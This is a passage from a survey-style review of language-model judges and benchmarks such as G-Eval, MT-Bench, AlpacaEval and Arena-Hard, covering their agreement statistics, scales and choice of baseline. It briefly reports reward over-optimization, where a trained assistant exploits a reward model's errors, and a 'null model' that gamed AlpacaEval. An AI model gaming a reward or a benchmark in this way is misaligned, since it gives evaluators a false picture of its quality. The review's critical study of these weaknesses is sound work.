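The weighting helped the weaker judge model more. On SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries on which Fu and colleagues had tested GPTScore, it raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. Kendall's tau for GPT-4 fell from 0.446 to 0.418, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how tau treats ties. If people rank four summaries and the judge model gives the top two a 4 and the bottom two a 3, the version of tau that adjusts for ties is 0.82. If finer scores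 then put one tied pair in the right order and the other in the wrong order, tau drops to 0.67, even though the scores still place the top two summaries above the bottom two. A lower tau therefore doesn't prove that the finer scores are worse, but breaking ties raises tau only when the resulting order is clearly better than a guess.

### G-Eval beside GPTScore

G-Eval became known for its average Spearman correlation of 0.514 on SummEval, compared with 0.417 for GPTScore in the same table. The two methods used different judge models.

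| Evaluator | Judge model | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | BART | 0.385 |
| G-Eval | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 0.401 |
| GPTScore | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 0.417 |
| UniEval, an earlier evaluator that answers questions about the text | T5 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval | GPT-4 | 0.514 |

With the same judge model, G-Eval scores slightly below GPTScore overall. It is slightly ahead on coherence, fluency and relevance, but on consistency, which measures whether the summary is faithful to the article's facts, it scores 0.386 compared with GPTScore's 0.449. GPTScore needs token probabilities, which were not available for GPT-4, so the table can't show which method would have done better with that model.

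Most of G-Eval's advantage seems to come from GPT-4. The correlation was still 0.500 without the evaluation steps, and 0.479 when Liu and colleagues cut the prompt down to a request for a rating from 1 to 5, with no definition of the criterion. Both figures are above those for GPTScore and UniEval. Using GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5 mattered most for catching unsupported claims. On QAGS, which tests for such claims, GPT-4 reached 0.611 and GPT-3.5 only 0.461, well below UniEval's 0.575. For replies in conversations, both judge models reached about 0.59.

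Liu and colleagues also warn that G-Eval may favour machine-written text. They took pairs of summaries, one by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, and grouped the pairs by which summary human judges had preferred. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in every group, including the one where people preferred the freelancer's. Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge model may apply the same idea of quality when rating as when writing. If developers used its scores to train new models, those models would learn to satisfy the judge model's criteria rather than people's.

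The evidence for this bias is weaker than it looks, because the human judges hardly agreed with each other about these pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their labels therefore barely separate the pairs where the freelancer's summary was better from those where GPT-3.5's was. If GPT-3.5's summaries were somewhat better overall, even an unbiased evaluator could give them the higher average score in all three groups.

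### MT-Bench

Liu and colleagues did not test G-Eval on free-form requests, and they note that such requests may need criteria that adapt to what each user wants. MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, covers these requests with 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A model that writes well but ignores the new constraint does badly on the follow-up.

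In rating mode, the judge model sees one answer, writes a short explanation and then gives a mark from 1 to 10. A model's MT-Bench score is the average of its 160 marks, one for each part of each question. In 2023, with GPT-4 as judge, the scores were 2.61 for LLaMA-13B, 6.39 for Vicuna-13B (the same model after training on conversations), 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 8.99 for GPT-4 itself, which left later models little room to score higher.

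In pairwise mode, the judge model is given two answers, explains its comparison and names a winner or a tie. Because the order of the answers affects the verdict, Zheng and colleagues run each comparison twice, swapping the order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

The number of pairwise verdicts grows quickly as models are added. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so judging 80 two-part questions in both orders takes 392,000 verdicts, compared with 8,000 ratings. But ratings can miss small differences, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which medium-sized judge models did better with comparisons than with ratings.

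Both prompts put the explanation before the verdict, so the explanation can influence it. A language model writes from left to right, so nothing it writes after a score can change that score. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that asking for an analysis raises agreement with people.

Explanations alone did not make GPT-4 reliable on mathematics. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. The answers in the prompt misled it even on problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to work out the solution first reduced the failures to 6, though it often copied mistakes from the answers it was judging. It did best when it first solved the problem without seeing the answers and its solution was then included in the prompt as a reference, which left 3 failures.

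### What "over 80%" counts

Zheng and colleagues summarize GPT-4's agreement with people as "over 80%". They used votes from their 58 expert judges and about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. To compare ratings with votes, they counted the answer with the higher rating as the winner.

| Who is compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| *MT-Bench, first part* | | |
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% | 85% |
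| GPT-4 (ratings) and a person | 60% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| *MT-Bench, follow-up* | | |
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (ratings) and a person | 59% | 84% |
| Two people | 67% | 82% |
| *Chatbot Arena* | | |
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a voter | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-4 (ratings) and a voter | 60% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 (pairwise) and a voter | 54% | 83% |
| Claude (pairwise) and a voter | 53% | 84% |

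The "over 80%" figure comes from the right-hand column, which excludes ties. In pairwise mode, a GPT-4 verdict that changed with the order of the answers also counted as a tie. Excluding ties left 859 of 1,343 comparisons on the first part of MT-Bench and 1,944 of 3,066 on Chatbot Arena. The excluded comparisons, more than a third in each case, probably included most of the close ones.

Leaving out ties also makes weak judge models look better. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 is four points behind GPT-4 without ties and ten points behind with them. GPT-3.5 picked a consistent winner less often than GPT-4, so only 1,567 of its comparisons counted in the score without ties. An evaluator that picked a winner only in easy cases could score very well this way and still be of little use.

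Some of the disagreement over ties in the left-hand column may come from different instructions. The expert judges' instructions asked them to use the tie button sparingly, but GPT-4's prompt contained no such request.

Zheng and colleagues also estimated the highest agreement with individual people that any evaluator could reach. No single verdict can match more of the voters than the majority verdict does. On the first part of MT-Bench, the majority matched individual people 81% of the time with ties included and 90% without. GPT-4 matched them 66% and 85% of the time, so it came close to the limit only when ties were left out. The estimated limit is slightly too high because each person's own vote helps decide the majority.

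When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, the voting page showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. It may also show that people are swayed by a well-argued case when the choice is close. To separate these two possibilities, the study would have needed to show some experts an equally fluent argument for the other side.

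### How the scale shapes the score

G-Eval's example prompts use scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 3, and MT-Bench uses 1 to 10. Researchers often convert such ratings to percentages and treat them as equivalent. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*. GPT-5-mini answered questions from six test sets and then rated its own answers on 13 scales, with the answers, the criteria and the rest of the prompt kept the same. The table shows average ratings for six of the scales, converted to a range from 0 to 100. Arena-Hard consists of difficult chat requests, IFEval of instructions with explicit constraints, and MATH-500 of maths problems with known answers.

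| Scale | Arena-Hard | IFEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 82.0 | 87.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 85.2 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 77.6 | 85.4 |

Even the ordinary change from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the Arena-Hard average by four points. Individual ratings moved more than the averages. Across the twelve other scales, 14.2% of ratings differed from the 0–5 rating of the same answer by more than 10 points. Some of that would happen anyway, because a judge model doesn't always give the same rating twice. But on average, 19.9% of ratings moved that far on tasks that called for more judgement, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers.

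The cause seems to be that judge models tend to choose certain numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because it is a round number near the top, but 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the model often chose 2.0, which converts to 95, so this odd-looking scale did little harm. The harm depends on how far the commonly chosen number lies from the end of the scale.

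Telling the judge model to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer helped a lot on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. On MATH-500, with a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 64.8% of ratings differed from the 0–5 rating by more than 10 points without this instruction, compared with 3.2% with it. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, probably because "excellent" is more open to interpretation.

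Kim and colleagues compared 17 judge models on science and maths questions, using the scales 0–5 and 0.74–1.48. The share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models were usually steadier, but the share was still 94.0% for Llama-3.1-70B. The share also varied with the language of the judging prompt, averaging 26.3% in English and 33.9% in Korean over the twelve scales for GPT-5-mini's answers to IFEval.

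The study shows that averages from different scales are not comparable. It does not show which scale comes closest to human ratings, or whether a change of scale would reorder a ranking, since its main experiment rated only one model's answers. Its data do point to a separate problem for rankings. GPT-5-mini gave the top mark in 78.9% of all cases on the 0–5 scale, so a better model could earn a higher rating only on the remaining fifth. Probability weighting would not help much if the judge model were nearly certain of the 5. A pairwise comparison avoids this ceiling because the judge model has to choose between two answers, even if both might deserve full marks.

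### Judges trained for the task

Each verdict from a closed model such as GPT-4 costs money, users have to send their data to another company, and the developer can change the model between two evaluations. For these reasons, several groups began training small open models as judges in 2023. They trained the models to reproduce example verdicts, usually written by a stronger model. The table draws on the survey by Gao and colleagues; B stands for a billion parameters.

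| Judge | Base model | Source of labels | Output | Criteria | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA, 7B | GPT-3.5, 300,000 | Winner or tie, a reason, and a reference answer of its own | General | Not needed |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna, 7B to 33B | GPT-4, 100,000 | Two scores, then reasons if wanted | General | Optional |
| Auto-J | LLaMA-2-Chat, 13B | GPT-4, 4,396 | Critique with a rating or a pairwise verdict | Implicit, from a set of 332 | Not needed |
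| Prometheus | LLaMA-2-Chat, 7B and 13B | GPT-4, 100,000 | Reason and rating | Stated in the prompt | Needed |
| Prometheus 2 | Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B | GPT-4, 200,000 | Reason with a rating or a pairwise verdict | Stated in the prompt | Needed |

PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus differ mainly in who sets the standard. PandaLM and JudgeLM apply a general notion of a good answer. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) describes Auto-J's training data as covering 58 kinds of request from real users, with criteria to suit each kind. Prometheus users write the criterion into the prompt and supply a reference answer. This makes Prometheus adaptable, but someone must first write a good answer to every question.

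Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) originally built *PandaLM* to help developers choose training settings. They had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of answers and discarded every verdict that changed when the answers swapped places. They then tested their judge on 999 comparisons labelled by three trained annotators. The 7B version matched the human label 59.3% of the time, and a later 70B version 66.9%. Writing out reasons and reference answers was essential. A version trained to give only the verdict scored 47.3%, no better than always choosing the second answer.

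GPT-4 scored only 66.5% on the same test, which seems low beside the figures from MT-Bench. This is mostly because of ties. Wang and colleagues recorded a tie whenever GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the responses, and their published counts add up to 330 ties for GPT-4 but only 105 for the annotators. At least 225 of GPT-4's roughly 335 errors were therefore ties where the annotators had picked a winner.

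Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, report that their model agrees with its teacher, GPT-4, more than 90% of the time. They point out that this is higher than the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench, but the two figures are not comparable because the first measures agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. On PandaLM's human labels, the 33B version of JudgeLM scored 75.2%. In the same study, Auto-J matched GPT-4's labels 74.9% of the time, which is also not a direct measure of its agreement with people.

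JudgeLM gives its scores before its reasons, which saves time when the reasons aren't needed. Its 7B version judged 5,000 pairs of answers in 3 minutes without reasons and in 50 minutes with them, on the same eight graphics processors. When Zhu and colleagues trained a version to explain first, it leaned less towards the first answer, but its agreement with GPT-4 barely changed (75.5%, compared with 75.9% for scores first). Both versions learned from explanations and differed only in the order, whereas the PandaLM comparison, whose result seems to contradict this one, removed the reasons and reference answers from training altogether.

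### What a trained judge inherits

A small model trained on another model's verdicts copies the teacher's biases as well as its skill, and can exaggerate them. It learns to assign high probability to the teacher's verdicts, and does best when its probabilities match how often the teacher gives each one. Suppose GPT-4 picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A student that matches it perfectly will give the longer answer a 60% chance of winning. If the student then always outputs its most probable verdict, it will pick the longer answer every time.

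Any random mistakes GPT-4 makes, by contrast, have no pattern in the text for the student to learn, so they largely cancel out over thousands of examples. A student can therefore become more accurate than its teacher, which may partly explain why JudgeLM beat GPT-4 on PandaLM's human labels. JudgeLM's greater consistency when the answers swap places may also have contributed.

A preference for whichever answer comes first is easy to remove from the training data, because swapping the two answers reveals it. PandaLM's developers could therefore filter it out, and Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM on both orders. A preference for a certain style is harder to detect because there is no equally simple test. Gao and colleagues warn that GPT-4's preference for its own kind of answer may persist in judges trained on its output. Measuring agreement with GPT-4 can't reveal this problem, since a judge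 that shares GPT-4's preferences scores higher as a result.

One solution is to train a judge on human votes. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena to predict a win for either answer or a tie. Before this training, the model was useless as a judge because between 22.5% and 78.8% of its replies, depending on the prompt, did not follow the required format. Afterwards it agreed with voters 56.8% of the time when ties were included and 85.5% when they were excluded, compared with 64% and 87% for GPT-4. That is a good result for a small model, but a judge trained on votes can also pick up the voters' own preferences. This experiment trained a judge without scores from GPT-4 before *Self-Judge* (2024), which presents its method as the first attempt to do so.

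Later judges combine several kinds of label. Themis, from 2024, learned from 67,000 examples with ratings by people and by GPT-4, and its developers kept the cases where the two were more consistent. Self-Taught trained LLaMA-3-70B over several rounds on verdicts that the model itself had produced. This removes the outside teacher but leaves the model's own preferences in place. CompassJudger-1 learned from 900,000 examples and can work with or without stated criteria. *FairJudge* (2026) cites M-Prometheus, a set of multilingual judges from 2025, among the more recent efforts. All of these judges become outdated quickly, because developers have to repeat the training to use a better base model.

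Since 2025, researchers have also trained judges with reinforcement learning. The judge writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, and is rewarded when the verdict matches the label. Imitation instead trains the judge to reproduce the teacher's explanation word for word, whether or not those words helped to reach the verdict. Rewarding only the verdict lets the judge find reasoning that works better, such as solving a maths problem before reading the answers closely. However, if the labels come from GPT-4, the judge can earn its reward by learning GPT-4's preferences.

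## AlpacaEval and counting wins against a fixed baseline

AlpacaEval grew out of a project that used a judge model's verdicts both to train assistants and to test them. To improve an instruction-following model, developers often collect thousands of human comparisons between pairs of its answers, then train it towards the answers people preferred. Few university groups can pay for new comparisons every time they try a new training method. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a simulator in which prompted language models replace the human annotators. A researcher could develop a method in the simulator and pay for human comparisons only at the end.

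### Why AlpacaFarm added mistakes on purpose

A single GPT-4 prompt already looked like a good simulated annotator, since it agreed with people about 65% of the time and people agreed with each other about 66% of the time. But training on its judgments gave misleading results. Many training methods use the comparisons to train a reward model to predict how much annotators would like an answer. The assistant then learns to write answers with a high predicted reward. If this goes on too long, the assistant starts to exploit the reward model's errors, and its answers get worse while the predicted reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization.

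With human comparisons, win rates rose and then fell as training went on. They never fell with GPT-4's comparisons, so a researcher using those would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. GPT-4's comparisons also wrongly favoured generating 1,024 answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward. In these comparisons, this method looked much better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, but the human data did not support that difference.

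Dubois and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. One person's verdict differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, but one GPT-4 verdict differed from the majority of three other GPT-4 verdicts only 10% of the time. They therefore built 13 simulated annotators from different models, prompts and worked examples, and reversed 25% of the verdicts at random. This raised the simulated disagreement rate to 43%, and over-optimization appeared as it had with people. Random reversals alone seemed enough to produce it, though the effect was strongest when they were combined with the varied annotators.

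The noise made AlpacaFarm a better simulator but made its verdicts less useful for training models. When people judged the finished models, the one trained with PPO on the noisy verdicts won 43% of comparisons with the baseline model, no better than the 44% it won before PPO. The model trained with PPO on verdicts from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the one trained with PPO on human comparisons won 55%.

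To test models, Dubois and colleagues kept the 13 annotators but dropped the random reversals, which would have halved the gaps between models without changing their order.

The paper gives the cost of 1,000 simulated comparisons as $6 in one passage and $12 in another. Crowd workers cost $300, or 25 to 50 times as much.

To validate the whole simulator, Dubois and colleagues compared the ranking of methods trained and judged in simulation with the ranking of the same methods trained and judged with people. The Spearman correlation was 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. In the published win rates for ten systems, the two rankings differ by two swaps of adjacent systems. Four of the ten were existing models, such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA 7B, for which only the judging differed. Without them the correlation is 0.94. Two of the remaining six had not learned from comparisons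 at all, so only four methods test whether training results carry over from simulation to people. Those four were in the same order in both rankings, but their win rates matched less closely. PPO, the best of them, beat the baseline model 55.1% of the time with people and 46.8% in simulation.

### From 805 instructions to a win rate

AlpacaEval, released in May 2023, keeps AlpacaFarm's instructions and method of counting wins but replaces its 13 annotators with a single judge prompt. The instructions come from five public collections: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. They include requests to explain the causes of the Great Depression, help someone improve their handwriting and turn a speech by Martin Luther King into a rap song.

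Dubois and colleagues chose this mixture to resemble real requests to a public demo of Alpaca, a small model from Stanford. They could not publish those requests, but they tested 11 systems on 200 of them and found that the win rates closely tracked those on the 805 instructions (r² = 0.97). This supports the choice of instructions but doesn't show whether the simulated annotators judge well, because they produced both sets of win rates.

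To score a model with AlpacaEval, the user first has it answer all 805 instructions. The baseline model's answers are collected in advance, and in the first version they came from text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. For each instruction, the evaluator puts the two answers in random order in a prompt that tells GPT-4 to rank them, then reads the winner from the reply. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a pair of identical answers as 0.5, and the average is the win rate. A model that wins on 483 of the 805 instructions and loses the rest has a win rate of 60%.

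AlpacaEval judges each pair of answers once, in a random order, while MT-Bench's pairwise mode judges each pair in both orders. A judge's preference for the first answer therefore adds noise to single AlpacaEval verdicts but roughly cancels out over the whole set. The random order depends only on the instruction, so every model's answer to a given instruction appears in the same position, and no model gets a more favorable order than another.

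Ranking 50 models against a fixed baseline takes 40,250 verdicts, compared with 986,125 for judging every pair of models. Adding a model to the baseline ranking takes another 805 verdicts and leaves the existing scores unchanged.

### Version 2.0

In the first version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons with the baseline, text-davinci-003, so better models could score only slightly higher. In January 2024, AlpacaEval's developers made GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge. They also shortened the judge's reply to a single token that names the better answer, and used the log-probabilities of the two possible tokens to compute a continuous preference between 0 and 1.

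Suppose the judge model gives the tested model's answer a 90% chance of being better on one instruction, 60% on a second and 20% on a third. Counting wins gives 2 out of 3, or 67%. The continuous version gives (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3, or 57%, because the narrow win on the second instruction counts for less. G-Eval's weighted ratings use the same idea. Since March 2024, the leaderboard has used a length-controlled win rate by default, which has a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena.

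The stronger baseline lowered everyone's scores. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4's score fell to 23.6% before any length control. Weak models ended up crowded near zero, and a baseline that nearly always wins makes them hard to tell apart. In the first version, Alpaca 7B scored 26.5%, 11 points ahead of text-davinci-001, an early GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions. In the second version, Alpaca 7B has 2.6%, and text-davinci-001 has 2.8% in a snapshot in *What is AlpacaEval?*, by the software company Klu. The judge changed at the same time, so the baseline may not be the only cause.

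### How an evaluator can beat one person

AlpacaEval's developers ran the leave-one-out test described earlier on many evaluators, using about 650 instructions with four human verdicts each. They also split the errors into bias and variance, though neither term has quite its usual statistical meaning. Bias is how often an evaluator's most common verdict out of four differs from the most common human verdict. Variance is how often one of the evaluator's verdicts differs from the majority of its other three.

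| Evaluator | Matches the human majority | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's GPT-4 evaluator (first version) | 69.2% | 28.4% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | 32.3% | 8.2% |
| One person | 65.7% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Claude | 65.3% | 32.4% | 18.5% |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 39.4% | 34.1% |

People have no bias by definition, since their own usual verdict sets the standard, so all their errors count as variance. GPT-4 has a bias of 28.4%, the share of instructions on which its usual verdict differs from the human one, but it is much more consistent than people are. Its variance adds only 2.4 points, for a total error of 30.8%, presumably because it changes its verdict mostly on close calls, where either answer has a similar chance of matching the majority.

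This doesn't make GPT-4 a better judge. In the earlier example, the invented annotators each pick the generally preferred answer 75% of the time, so one of them matches the majority of three others 67% of the time. An evaluator that always gives the same verdict on the same instruction could pick the generally preferred answer on 80% of instructions and the wrong one on the other 20%, perhaps because it can't follow arithmetic. It would match the majority of three 71% of the time, more often than the single annotator does.

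Collecting more verdicts would improve accuracy with human judges but not with the evaluator. The majority of 25 people would pick the preferred answer more than 99% of the time, while asking the evaluator 25 times would still give 80%, because it would get the same instructions wrong every time. If a model happens to do well on exactly those instructions, its score will be too low no matter how many verdicts the user collects.

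AlpacaEval's developers describe their GPT-4 evaluator as "better than humans on all the considered metrics", meaning price, speed and agreement with the majority. Its lead on agreement is 3.5 points, but with 650 instructions each percentage has a standard error of up to 1.9 points, so part of the lead could be luck. Always picking the longer answer, which requires no reading, gives an agreement rate only 3.5 points below a person's and 7 points below GPT-4's. The developers think their table probably overstates how biased the judge models are, because four people are too few to establish the usual human verdict reliably.

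### Ranking models, and the developers' own limits

The developers' table also gives each evaluator's rank correlation with a human ranking, but for only nine models. An evaluator from the Vicuna project reaches 0.98, although it agrees with the human majority on only 65.3% of instructions. AlpacaEval's own evaluator reaches 0.97. With so few models, that gap amounts to one extra swap of adjacent models in the ranking, so it is no reason to prefer either evaluator.

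Large differences in rank correlation are more informative. A rule that always chooses the longer answer has a rank correlation of 0.27, while Claude's is 0.93, even though Claude agrees with people only three points more often on single instructions. The rule's errors all favour wordy models, so they do not average out. The developers tested their own evaluator more firmly against about 18,000 human verdicts on 22 systems, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.94 between its win rates and the human ones.

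The developers recommend AlpacaEval for quick checks during development and advise against using it for important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Its instructions are mostly simple, which probably understates the gap between the best closed models and open ones. The judge models give more weight to style than to factual accuracy. AlpacaEval also doesn't measure harm, so a good win rate doesn't show that a model is safe to release.

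They are equally open about the limits of their validation. The human verdicts came from 16 crowd workers, who also tended to favour style over accuracy. Comparing automatic verdicts with human ones does not show that win rates against a single baseline are a good way to rank models.

### Arena-Hard and WildBench

Two benchmarks from 2024 address the problem of simple instructions. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how the group behind Chatbot Arena built one of them, Arena-Hard, from requests that visitors typed on its site. The developers sorted 200,000 requests into more than 4,000 topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo then scored each request from 0 to 7, with one point for each criterion it met: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world use. The developers took 250 topics with an average score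 of at least 6 and drew two requests from each, for a total of 500.

They also checked that high-scoring requests separate models better. They compared GPT-4 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 requests at each score, and GPT-4's win rate rose with the score. High-scoring requests are therefore useful for ranking strong models, but they make the test narrower because most of those chosen are well-defined technical problems. A model's rank on Arena-Hard is therefore weak evidence of how well it gives everyday advice.

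Arena-Hard's first version used GPT-4-0314, the original GPT-4 from March 2023, as its baseline and GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. The judge writes its own answer to each request before comparing the two models' answers. It then chooses one of five verdicts: A is much better, A is better, they are about equal, B is better or B is much better. A heavy defeat lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, so testing a model takes 1,000 verdicts and costs about $25. The evaluator fits Bradley-Terry strengths to the results of all models and converts each strength into a win rate against the baseline.

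Arena-Hard's harder requests seem to improve agreement with human rankings. In controlled comparisons, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment* (2025) found that they always led to a higher correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking than AlpacaEval's instructions did. Part of this advantage may come from Arena-Hard taking its requests from Chatbot Arena, whose votes also serve as the human reference.

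WildBench also takes its 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots. In its pairwise mode, the judge model gives its verdict on a similar five-point scale, and it receives a checklist for each task. WildBench compares every model with three baselines of different strength, so a model that is much stronger or weaker than one baseline can still be close in strength to another.

### How the baseline changes the ranking

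In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (March 2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues measured how much the choice of a single baseline affects the ranking of models. They used 22 models and the 750 requests of Arena-Hard 2.0 (500 hard problems and 250 creative writing tasks). Five open judge models each compared every pair of models on every request, making 866,250 comparisons in all. From these, the researchers worked out the ranking that each of the 22 models would have produced as the baseline. They compared each of these rankings with the one based on all pairs and with Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

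The table shows six of the baselines, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column gives the share of requests on which two models got different verdicts against the baseline, averaged over all pairs of models.

| Baseline model | Tau with the all-pairs ranking | Tau with the human ranking | Requests that separate two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
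| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.870 | 0.381 | 53.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

Tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, depending on the baseline. At 0.32 about a third of model pairs are in the wrong order, and at 0.58 about a fifth are. o3, the strongest of the 22 models, was the worst baseline on both measures. Against the all-pairs ranking, very weak baselines such as Llama 4 Maverick did almost as badly. Mid-ranked models did best. The effect of a weak baseline is less clear against the human ranking, where Llama 4 Maverick's tau of 0.448 is close to the average of 0.480.

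The top figure of 0.58 probably includes some luck. Using all pairs with the same judge gave a tau of only 0.495 with the human ranking, and there is no obvious reason why a ranking based on a fraction of those comparisons should be more accurate. With 22 baselines, a few will come out ahead by chance. The low score for o3 is harder to attribute to chance, because o3 was the worst baseline for all five judges on both measures.

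The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used all pairs, tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.33 for the weakest judge to 0.51 for the strongest, a difference of 0.18. For a fixed judge, they reported a difference of 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines.

### Comparisons that every model loses

Strong baselines rank models poorly because many of their comparisons don't help distinguish the models. The order of two models depends on the difference between their win rates, and an instruction changes that difference only if one model beats the baseline and the other doesn't. Against a strong baseline, both often lose. On about 500 of the 750 instructions, every other model lost when o3 was the baseline, so a plain count of wins could use only the remaining 250 to rank them. A very weak baseline has the same problem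 because every model beats it.

Finer verdicts recover some of this information. A five-step scale can still separate a model that loses narrowly from one that loses heavily. This is presumably why o3 separated two models on 45% of requests on average, more than the third that would be possible from counting wins alone. AlpacaEval 2.0's continuous preference should also help, because a losing response with a 30% chance of winning scores higher than one with a 5% chance.

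Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many requests a reliable comparison needs. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the requests that separate them. Detecting this with 80% probability, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, takes 617 such requests. With the most informative baseline, 61% of requests separate two models, so the benchmark would need 1,012 requests. With o3 as the baseline it would need 1,372, and Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750. A test that also uses the size of each win lowers the number to 930 for an average baseline, which is still more than Arena-Hard 2.0 has. If the better model did better on 60% of the separating requests, a benchmark of 341 requests would be enough even with o3 as the baseline.

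AlpacaEval reported in 2023 that 150 instructions could separate 74 of 78 pairs of models. The models ranged from very weak ones to GPT-4, and large differences are easy to detect, but developers today usually want to compare two versions of a model that differ only slightly.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same pattern when they ranked 11 models on the AlpacaEval instructions with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. With Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B as the baseline, only one of the 55 pairs of models was in a different order from the all-pairs ranking. With GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), apparently the baseline of AlpacaEval 2.0, six pairs were in a different order, the second-worst result. Falcon 40B, a weak model, was the worst baseline, with eleven pairs in a different order.

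Even with a well-chosen baseline, the model with the higher win rate may not be the one people would prefer. Suppose models A and B each answer 100 instructions. On 40 of them, both beat the baseline and B's answer is better than A's. On 20, A beats the baseline and B doesn't. On the last 40, both lose to the baseline, but B's answer is less bad. A's win rate is 60% and B's is 40%, yet B would win 80 of the 100 direct comparisons. This can happen even when the evaluator's verdicts are all consistent, because it never compares A with B.

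For this reason, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against a separate baseline where direct comparison is practical. With three models, comparing all pairs takes no more verdicts than comparing each with an outside baseline. If a researcher wants to compare a new training method with similar existing ones, they recommend using the newly trained model as the baseline and drawing no conclusions about how the other models compare with each other. For a long leaderboard, they recommend choosing a baseline of middling strength after a small trial, since ten requests were enough to spot the least informative baselines. As models improve, a middling baseline becomes a weak one, so a leaderboard that keeps its baseline for years will slowly lose its ability to separate the best models.

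### A leaderboard without its judge

AlpacaEval has kept the same baseline since January 2024. The *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* lists the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. Current models would beat the baseline's answers on most instructions, which again leaves little room to distinguish strong models by win rate, the problem version 2.0 was meant to fix.

The judge's retirement is a more immediate problem. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for both the judge and GPT-4-0314, the baseline of the first Arena-Hard. Losing a baseline model does little harm because its answers are saved, but without the judge nobody can use OpenAI's standard service to produce new scores comparable with the old ones. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope still lists the retired model as the default judge for AlpacaEval.

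Klu calls AlpacaEval stale as of October 2026. The benchmark's leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024 and contains no models from 2025 or 2026, so it cannot help anyone choose between current assistants. Its final scores are also hard to trust. The highest, a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, belongs to a "null model" submitted to show that the benchmark could be gamed. Several of the five best ordinary entries are systems built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and score above 75%.

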